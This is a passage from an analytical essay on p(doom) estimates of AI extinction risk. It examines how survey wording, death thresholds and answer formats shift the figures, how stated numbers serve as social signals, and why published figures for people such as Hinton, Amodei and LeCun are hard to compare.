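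Chance could explain the difference between the medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. In the control group 51% did, compared with 47% of the general group, so a difference of about four people in a hundred was enough to double the median. Chance is less likely to explain the 3.2-point gap between the means, because with answers this varied it would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The control version also had the higher mean in a smaller 2022 survey, at 20.5% against 15.7%.

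Many respondents probably had no figure ready and made one up from whatever the question brought to mind. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. "Future AI advances" might suggest better chatbots and medical scanners, while "human inability to control" AI describes a disaster that is already under way. The second, more detailed scenario may therefore seem more likely than the first, even though the first includes it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have misread the control question as asking for the chance of extinction *if* humans can't control AI.

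Limiting the question to the next hundred years lowered the mean answer only from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. The small difference could mean that respondents put nearly 90% of the risk within the next century, or that those given no time limit were thinking of the next century anyway.

### Five outcomes to share out

Everyone in the survey also answered a question in a different format. They assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

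That is hard to reconcile with the 16.2% from the general version. "Extremely bad" ought to include extinction and severe disempowerment, and assuming that such powerful AI exists should, if anything, raise the risk. Because the same people answered both questions, the mean for the broader event can be lower only if some of them gave it a lower probability. Those people either contradicted themselves or did not think that permanent, severe disempowerment would be extremely bad. The format may explain the difference, because dividing 100% among five outcomes, four of them milder than extinction, makes people think about all the ways things could turn out fine.

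Grace and colleagues call the answers to these questions "mostly consistent", which is true of the medians. The wording made much more difference in the survey's timing questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the roughly 70-year gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour as a framing effect.

### Naming extinction

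Every version of the question used the word "extinction". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions came from the viewpoint of people already concerned with existential risk. Another large survey let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. The person who read and categorised thousands of these answers wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the researchers' worries were more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

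These results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still answer an open question by writing about deepfakes, which are already here. Neither kind of question can replace the other, since an open question shows what people think about most, while a question that names extinction shows how likely they think it is once someone has brought it up.

AI Impacts has a partial answer to Dietterich. Its invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of very capable AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so the figure was not produced by a group of people already worried about AI. But this doesn't show how respondents would have answered a differently worded question, and people who have barely thought about a topic are presumably the most easily swayed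 by wording. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. It suspects the fraction could be low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters when they had the chance.

### Percentages and odds

A far larger effect appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They estimated the chance of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of the world's population died within five years. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, so an outcome with 4,000 survivors would still count as extinction.

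The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the 3% from the tournament's AI experts. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X" instead of as a percentage. Their estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, according to Grace and colleagues. A drop of exactly six orders of magnitude from 2% would give 1 in 50 million.

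The institute changed the examples and the format at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Both could plausibly lower the answers. Someone filling in a percentage is likely to think of whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Someone who has just read about lightning may look for a number that makes extinction sound rarer than a lightning strike.

If the same thing happened to the AI researchers, their 5% could reflect a belief thousands of times smaller. AI Impacts doubts this. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would more likely enter 0 or 1 than 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be rounded versions of a tiny fraction. And if thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest figures, but they give similar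 or somewhat higher ones.

These are good reasons to think that the researchers' 5% was not a reporting error. They don't show that the college graduates' 2% reflected their beliefs better than one in tens of millions did. I suspect most of the graduates had no belief precise enough for either number to represent. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

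### How many deaths

The death toll specified in a question also changes the answers, as it should, since a smaller disaster is more likely. It also affects how much people seem to disagree, so the same tournament could be reported as showing a deep split or a fairly mild one. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the tournament's experts gave a median of 6% and the superforecasters 1%, a ratio of six. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%, a ratio of about two.

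The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. LEAP surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters every month, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In May and June 2026, the panel's median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050.

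Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, while members of the public gave it only 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had been the least worried of the three groups about AI-caused extinction. Whether superforecasters seem relaxed about AI therefore depends on which disaster the question describes.

The questions on the AIRO dashboard range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. For the highest threshold, its AI forecasters put the risk from AI at under 0.5% by 2030, and Harford adds that they put the risk from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. The MIT and Queensland survey, which covers the same years as the 2030 figure, includes estimates above 10%, but its threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, and AIRO's is over 800 times as high.

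### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, attendees at Nate Soares's talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the matched answers of 89 people. Beforehand, the median answer was 40–60% and the mean, using the midpoint of each range, was 50.5%. About an hour later, after a short talk, a discussion that included counterarguments, and audience questions, the median was 60–80% and the mean was 56.9%.

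The median before the talk was about ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%. The organisers had added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which should raise the figure of anyone who expects regulation to help. They also replaced the empty box with seven ranges. The middle range was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale. The researchers' 5% would have fallen on the border between the two lowest ranges.

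Kestin and Soares mention both changes and warn against a direct comparison. They think the gap probably also reflects two years of progress in AI between the surveys and an audience that had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title. Nobody can separate these causes, because everyone in the audience got the same wording. If the organisers had left out the added assumption for a random half of the audience, the difference between the two halves' answers would have shown its effect.

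The rise after the talk is a separate effect, since the people and the wording stayed the same. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The arguments may have persuaded the newcomers. Kestin and Soares add that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI threatens everyone may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. One of the two authors was the speaker, which also matters.

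### The same words, different people

The Harvard audience was also asked whether they agreed with a statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% agreed. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Since the wording was the same, the gaps must come from differences between the groups, events between the surveys, or both.

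The tournament's forecasts are easier to compare, because everyone answered the same questions in the same months. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, so the results don't show which group deserves more trust. Both had underestimated AI progress.

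Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of the people in a forecasting survey gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance. Only 38% of AI Impacts' respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance when asked a similar question. Epoch AI describes its forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040, a common outlook among people who work on AI safety.

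In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models in November. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers', but their mean was 10.2%, well below the researchers' 16.2%, so which group's estimate is higher depends on the average quoted. The models' answers were also much closer together, with the middle 90% running from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgements. In 18% of cases the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably repeat published human estimates to some extent, including AI Impacts' own.

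### Fifty-nine leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic unrelated to AI would count. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the downstream effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI Impacts had asked about "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment, meaning as permanent and severe as extinction, but here the disempowerment only had to be permanent. Leaving out AI and dropping the severity condition should both raise the figure, while the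 2100 deadline should lower it if it has any effect.

Respondents also decided for themselves what "disempowerment" meant. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

Even so, I think most of the gap between 25% and the researchers' 5% comes from who was surveyed. Changing the cause or the time limit in the question moved AI Impacts' mean by only a few points, and people who have made existential risk their career have mostly already concluded that the risk is high. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, and had highlighted essays from the same cluster before the survey. An organiser agreed that guests were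 selected this way but thought the essays had less influence than the critic believed.

### What each question leaves open

None of these surveys specifies all five parts of a complete estimate. Four of the parts fit in a table:

| Survey | Outcome | Causes | Deadline | Assumption about policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general version | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Any advance in AI | None | None |
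| Persuasion Tournament | A tenth of humanity dead, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI, with no rule for shared causes | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Any advance in AI | None | Companies largely unimpeded |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any, including causes other than AI | 2100 | None |
| LEAP | More than a tenth of humanity dead | "AI-related" | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None, though some versions fix the speed of AI progress |
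| AIRO | A tenth of humanity dead | AI | Several | None |

Survey organisers who defined the outcome by deaths made it precise, but they excluded an AI takeover in which no one died. Those who asked about disempowerment included that case, but didn't know what respondents took the word to mean.

Even LEAP, the most carefully specified of the human surveys, is vague about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. Some of those who gave a higher share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible disaster that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others rejected this and treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right. Part of their disagreement may be over what "AI-related" means.

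To calculate an overall risk from LEAP's scenarios, readers also need a probability for rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert put it at 23%, but a reader argued that the institute had misreported the answers to that question.

None of the questions specifies the fifth part, the kind of belief. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered alone, mostly without having thought much about the subject, so their figures are probably close to independent impressions. The tournament's forecasters exchanged arguments for months and had an incentive to be accurate, so they had reason to take each other's estimates into account. Their 3% and the researchers' 5% may therefore reflect different kinds of belief as well as different questions.

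## P(doom) as a sign of group membership

A person who says "my p(doom) is 30%" may be reporting a belief she has thought about, either an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence, as Carlsmith did when he multiplied the probabilities of his six premises. But she may have formed neither. She may instead be expressing how worried she is, so that "30%" means roughly "very worried", or showing which group she belongs to, as football fans do when they wear a team's scarf.

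People often use a p(doom) figure to give an estimate, express alarm and show whose side they are on, all at once. Hubinger presumably meant his "over 10%" sincerely, but by stating it he also told the public that he was alarmed and that he sided with Coxon.

If a p(doom) figure is a credence, a listener can do arithmetic with it, such as averaging it with other people's. If it expresses concern, the listener can only use it to rank speakers roughly. Someone who says 30% is more worried than someone who says 3%, but probably not ten times as worried. If it signals group membership, the listener mainly learns who the speaker's friends are, and the speaker might have given a different number if they had different friends.

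Axios reports that inside AI companies, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Outsiders take it literally, as passengers would if Boeing's head of safety told them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way to express the strength of a belief. That criticism is fair when a worried person picks a percentage to sound rigorous, but less fair when someone can explain where the percentage came from.

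Even a carefully considered probability can be very rough. Christiano advises treating his numbers as having half a significant figure. Taken literally, this means that two of them count as different only if one is about three times the other (a factor of the square root of ten). By that standard, 3%, 10% and 30% are different answers, but 10% and 15% are the same. Most published figures should probably be read no more precisely than that.

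### The question at parties

Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in December 2023 that people in Silicon Valley were asking for each other's p(doom) as an icebreaker. Andrew Marantz described the same habit in the *New Yorker* three months later, in an article about people in the San Francisco area who fear AI.

In *The doom scale*, Levin, an executive at an AI startup, describes a party she attended in a San Francisco mansion, where Kevin, a researcher at a big AI company, casually asked for her p(doom). Diana, a product manager, put her own at 35. She said Kevin's was around 60, "even though he bought a Tesla this week", and she could also recite figures for Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

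Levin wondered whether "doom" meant the end of humanity, global unemployment or an economic crisis. Nobody had defined it, but she settled on "maybe twenty", if only because she is an optimist by nature. A number chosen that way can hardly be a considered credence, though it did place her below Diana and Kevin and let the conversation carry on. She writes that everyone there understood that a person's number doesn't really mean much.

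By Christiano's standard, Diana and Kevin gave the same answer, because 60 is less than twice 35.

A p(doom) figure can signal which group someone belongs to even when its value is unclear. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explains p(doom) as a score out of 100, on which 5 means a 5% chance, and then gives the writer's own figure as "maybe 0.05". On that scale, 0.05 is one chance in 2,000. If the writer had switched to ordinary probabilities without noticing, it is one in 20, the same as the median researcher's estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The ambiguity probably mattered little to readers, because the writer had already called the figure "very low" and went on to joke that humanity would be fine, which showed that the writer was not a "doomer".

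### A password for insiders

Isaac King urged people on LessWrong to stop using the term "p(doom)", partly because he thought it had become a shibboleth, a word that marks insiders. He wrote that people worried about existential risk celebrate when someone in power uses the term, while outsiders find it easy to mock. He said many insiders had also begun to state a high p(doom) to show that they belonged or to start a conversation, which made it harder to discuss the real probability honestly.

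Anyone who uses "p(doom)" fluently shows that they know the subculture's vocabulary, whatever figure they give. The figure shows how far they agree with other people who use the term. A critic who answers "0.1%", for example, disagrees with most of them.

King admitted that his evidence was thin, labelling the post complete speculation, somewhat informed by a great deal of arguing on Twitter. As an example of pressure to give a high figure, he cited a joke he had seen there and couldn't find again. The joke was that people with too low a p(doom) would lose access to the "cuddle pile" of effective altruists, members of a movement for doing as much good as possible.

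One reader objected that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone marks a person as a member of the group far more strongly than using an abbreviation does, and that outsiders find the belief much easier to ridicule. King replied that people react more to short phrases than to ideas, and gave the example of people who refuse the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities.

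When Coxon resigned, he warned that AI could kill everyone but gave no probability. Opponents still assigned him to a political camp within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) describes a thread that presented Coxon, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

### Doomers and accelerationists

People often call someone with a high p(doom) a doomer. Accelerationists, by contrast, want AI developed as fast as possible, and many use the label "e/acc", for effective accelerationism. King reported that they commonly dismiss any p(doom) as a made-up number, so refusing to give one can also signal group membership.

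Business Insider defined a doomer as someone with a high p(doom), who therefore thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly. This definition combines a forecast with an opinion about policy, and a person can easily hold one without the other. Someone might give doom a 5% chance and still consider the risk far too high. Someone else might say 50% but oppose a slowdown because they think it would only let a more careless company take the lead.

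Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the word differently again. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risks. Yet he has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Sorting people by their numbers alone would make Amodei more of a doomer than Hinton, whose adjusted figure is 10% to 20%, although the two men are describing different outcomes.

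When people treat a p(doom) figure as a sign of group membership, they have a reason to adjust the figure they give, so it can change even when their belief hasn't. Suppose a researcher's credence is 12%. At a party where most guests say 50%, she says 25% so that nobody thinks she is complacent. The next day she tells a journalist 5% so that nobody thinks she is a crank.

King described pressure to give higher figures, but Coxon described the opposite. In a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Coxon said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear to him in private. Both could be right, since King was writing about insiders talking to each other and Coxon about company leaders talking to the public.

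### What else a forecast is for

Harford lists several reasons besides accuracy for making a prediction. The most common is small talk, which he calls "a kind of cognitive snack food", and Levin's party is a good example.

Another purpose is to attract attention. He writes that the people selling AI have certainly attracted it, and that they may be distracting everyone from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises.

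People can also build a reputation on their forecasts. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. His method didn't work especially well, but he became very successful by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Nobody could do the same with a correct forecast of extinction, because no one would be alive to hear about it. Someone who wants a reputation from p(doom) has to earn it now, by sounding serious or brave to the people around them, which makes it unusually tempting to choose a figure to suit that audience.

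In one of Harford's examples, a forecast saved the forecaster's life. An astrologer correctly predicted the death of a lady at the court of Louis XI of France, and the king decided to execute him. Louis first asked him to predict his own death, and the astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king.

Traffic and weather forecasts often help people decide what to do, but accuracy alone may not make a forecast useful. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without seriously asking what kind of machine would supply it, when much of that demand was about to go to laptops and game consoles. A p(doom) could likewise be accurate but unhelpful if it didn't indicate what to guard against.

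### Fear as advertising

In September 2026 several critics argued that AI companies' staff talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Such attention can be worth a lot of money to a company about to sell shares. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who warn that AI could wipe out humanity mean that their work is "maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment.

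Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably also profit from spending on AI safety. She cares less about what tech executives believe than about when they gave their warnings, which was just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

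The dates don't support Ball's version. Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in 2002 and Tyler was using "p(doom)" by 2009, while OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The companies have certainly drawn more attention to the story, but they did not invent it. Levin says the influence ran the other way, and that Sam Altman and OpenAI's senior researchers started the organisation because they believed devoutly in Yudkowsky's warnings.

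Some people have also given up jobs to deliver the warning. Fortune (2026) lists three who left before Coxon did. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Quitting was an unreliable way to get publicity, since Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million, compared with over 100 million for Coxon's within days.

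How much each of them sacrificed is less clear. Hinton was 75 and, as Harford notes, cited his age as well. Leike went to work for Anthropic, a competitor.

Resignations are also no evidence about the people who stay, who still benefit if their company does well. The September warnings seem to have hurt the companies, at least at first. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after them, and David Sacks wanted Anthropic's listing paused. Axios reports that people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", which suggests they disagreed about whether it had helped his employer. Hubinger had also said that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, whereas an advertiser would more naturally have said that the product was powerful and under control.

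Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offers the further reply that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months in advance, so their staff are often warning about progress that outsiders can't see. Outsiders therefore have a reason to listen to these warnings but can't check them.

These replies don't answer a milder form of the charge. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, accepts in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the danger may be real. He argues that a warning can also be an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it, because people will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering email. He is probably right. But if sincere and cynical warnings help sales equally, a warning's effect on sales can't show whether it is sincere.

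A speaker's sincerity is also a separate question from the forecast's quality. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy, but he liked Coxon's thread because it "cast light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking".

### Telling a badge from a belief

The easiest way to check whether someone's p(doom) is a considered credence is to ask what the number refers to and why it isn't half as large. Someone with a considered credence can usually name an outcome and a date, and their figure should fall or stay the same if the date moves from 2100 to 2030. Levin couldn't have passed this test at the party. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because people in the subculture have heard the standard arguments many times and can repeat them whether or not their own figure depends on them.

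A credence should also change when the evidence does. One LessWrong commenter, a forecaster, described going from 70% to 80% and later from 80% to 60%. The rise made them think harder about whether they were doing the most useful work, and the fall made them more confident that their work could succeed. Then they wondered whether it was "the other way around", with confidence in the work lowering the number. A figure that changes may therefore still reflect the mood of the speaker or their friends. It is better evidence of a real credence if the speaker says in advance what would change it, or changes it when the people around them don't change theirs.

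Kevin's purchase of a Tesla was a weak reason for Diana to doubt his p(doom) of 60%. He can enjoy the car for several years before most of the dates people give for doom, and someone who may have no future has less reason to save for it. Levin reports that some people with high numbers spend their money quickly and tell relatives not to save.

A pension is a better test of sincerity than a car. If Kevin thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will kill him before he can retire, each dollar he puts into a pension is worth only 40% of what it would otherwise be worth to him, so he should save much less. For someone at 10%, the dollar would keep 90% of its value, and that person would save almost as much as someone at zero. A person's savings might therefore show that a stated 60% is insincere, but they could hardly show that about a stated 10%. They show nothing about a speaker who counts disempowerment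 as doom and expects to live through it comfortably.

It is hard to tell from people's jobs whether they believe the p(doom) they state. An engineer who says 60% and works on making AI more capable may not believe the figure. She may also believe it but want the salary, or think the company would carry on without her and be slightly less careful.

People have less reason to try to impress others when their answers are anonymous. An experimenter could ask AI safety researchers for their p(doom) after telling a random half that their names would appear beside their answers and promising the rest anonymity. If the named group's median was 30% and the anonymous group's was 20%, naming respondents would have raised the median by about ten percentage points.

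Nobody seems to have run this experiment or published any other measurement of signalling in p(doom). King's claim is an observation by someone who had spent a lot of time in these arguments, and the accounts from parties fit it. Neither shows whether signalling typically moves a figure by one percentage point or by thirty.

### Paying for accuracy

Political scientists have measured something similar in surveys. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Respondents may believe these answers, or may just be showing support for their party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, separated the two by offering randomly chosen respondents small payments for correct answers. The payments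 gave people a reason to say what they thought, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When respondents could also earn money for admitting they didn't know, it shrank by about four-fifths.

The second result may be more relevant to p(doom). Much of the apparent disagreement came from people who knew they didn't know the answer but took a side when they had nothing to lose by it. A party guest who has to name a number is in much the same position.

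Payment is hard to apply to extinction because nobody can collect afterwards. Suppose an organiser asks for a probability q that something will happen, and pays $100 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't happen and $100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if it does. For an ordinary event, people expect to earn the most by stating their true credence. But if the event is human extinction, the second payment is worthless, and someone whose true credence is p expects

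(1 − p) × $100 × (1 − q²)

This is highest when q is zero, whatever p is. A person who is 60% sure of extinction and wants the money should answer 0%.

A sceptic could instead pay first, giving a pessimist $100 today in return for her promise to pay back a larger sum in ten years if anyone is alive. Suppose that, with no risk of extinction, she would accept 5% interest a year and so repay $163. If she gives extinction a 10% chance, she should be willing to promise up to $181, because she expects to repay in only 90% of futures. But someone who sees no risk and is slightly more impatient, accepting 6% a year, would promise $179. The sceptic can't tell her pessimism from ordinary impatience, and he also has to trust her to pay.

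Researchers could pay people for accurate forecasts of smaller disasters, such as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people within three years. If doomers and accelerationists gave very different answers when unpaid but similar answers when paid for accuracy, they would have been exaggerating their disagreement about that event. They might still disagree sincerely about extinction, because a person can expect few accidents from today's systems but think superintelligence would kill everyone.

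## Setting published figures side by side

Several websites collect p(doom) figures from well-known people, and journalists and economists quote from them. It is hard to tell from these lists how far doomers and accelerationists disagree, because the people on them were rarely answering the same question.

### The lists

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, opens its *List of p(doom) values* with a warning that people define the term differently and often leave out the time horizon. The list still ranks everyone on a single scale. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the top, and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, is near the bottom. For comparison, the list also ranks other dangers among them, including Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a shark attack. The shark attack figure has a time horizon because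 the list gives it as a yearly risk.

A few entries have notes, which can matter more than the number. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is listed at 40%, and according to the note beside his name, the remaining 60% is largely "we can pause". His p(doom) is only 40% because he thinks a pause is quite likely. If the pause accounts for 50 of the 60 percentage points, his p(doom) without a pause is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%.

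Notes also get lost. An older version of PauseAI's list specified that Vitalik Buterin's figure was for AI takeover, but the current version doesn't.

In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026), a programmer, describes looking up the term on Wikipedia after Hubinger's post went viral. The page has a table of about forty people, with a notes column that mostly gives their jobs. Only about a dozen entries have a footnote on what the figure means, though the table gives both of Hinton's figures and labels each correctly.

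Michael Aird had a different aim when he announced Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates* in April 2020. He hoped that a large collection of estimates would stop readers from fixing on a single number. He had noticed that people kept quoting one informal survey of researchers from 2008, which had influenced his own choice of career, and he expected them to treat Ord's new estimates the same way. The first link in his post led to a blank copy of the spreadsheet, where readers could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. He warned that it is often hard to tell what someone is estimating, and in the spreadsheet he asked readers to point out any estimates he had misinterpreted.

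AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database and has a column for what each person estimated. Several people appear more than once. In 2019 Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of a significant risk of harm from AI at 60–70% with no safety efforts, 30–40% with middling efforts and 10–20% with the best efforts. Anyone compiling a list with one line per person would have to choose between these estimates.

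The same page breaks down an estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who has since changed his mind. The scenarios he counted as existential risk from AI by 2100 add up to about 25%. Human extinction makes up only 1.2 percentage points of that. Another 7 points are for futures in which AI broadly shares human values but people still cause an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds.

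### Eight people in one table

The figures at the two ends of the lists are less definite than they look. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey by Severin Field, lists Yampolskiy at 99%, while Scribner's article lists him at 99.99%. That difference of less than one percentage point reduces humanity's chance of avoiding doom from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

LeCun's usual figure is under 0.01%, which PauseAI explains as "less likely than an asteroid". In September 2026, Scribner reported a newer comparison from LeCun, who said any guess would be a wild one but thought doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who gives a nuclear holocaust a 5% chance could give AI doom a 1% chance and still agree with him, although 1% is a hundred times 0.01%.

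All eight people below appear on both PauseAI's list and Wikipedia's. "Not stated" means that the speaker's reported words don't include that part. If the outcome comes from somebody else's account, the table lists that person's name.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Causes | Time window | Policy assumption | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | under 0.01% | Extinction, to judge by the asteroid | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
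| Buterin | 12% | "Doom", including at least 9% for extinction by 2050 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Musk | 10–20% | AI takeover, according to Hinton | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI takeover | AI systems themselves | Not stated | Not stated | All-things-considered |
| Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic result | AI, or people using it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
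| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Takeover, war and other effects of rapid change | Within ten years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts to avoid takeover | Not stated |
| Yampolskiy | 99–99.99% | Existential catastrophe, according to Field | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

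Of the 32 cells to the right of the outcome, 26 are "not stated". Christiano alone fills three of the other six.

### How Hinton's takeover became extinction

In a 2025 television interview, Hinton said there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" and called this a "wild guess". Fortune quoted his words, and CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* accurately paraphrased them as a risk that AI will eventually take control.

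The Guardian had reported the same range in December 2024 as the chance of human extinction within 30 years. In September 2026 Axios also gave it as the chance of extinction, but without a time frame. Hinton may have used the same range for both takeover and extinction at different times. If he did, and his views hadn't changed, he must think that nearly every takeover would kill everyone.

In the same interview, Hinton said the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, and LeCun, at under 0.01%, apparently disagree, since both figures fall outside that range.

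### How badly is "really, really badly"?

Amodei has answered the question at least three times, in slightly different words. In July 2023 he saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", according to Fortune (2023). By October he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, as quoted in Newcomer's *AI kills us all with Daniel H Wilson*. He probably said this in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), an interview with a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe.

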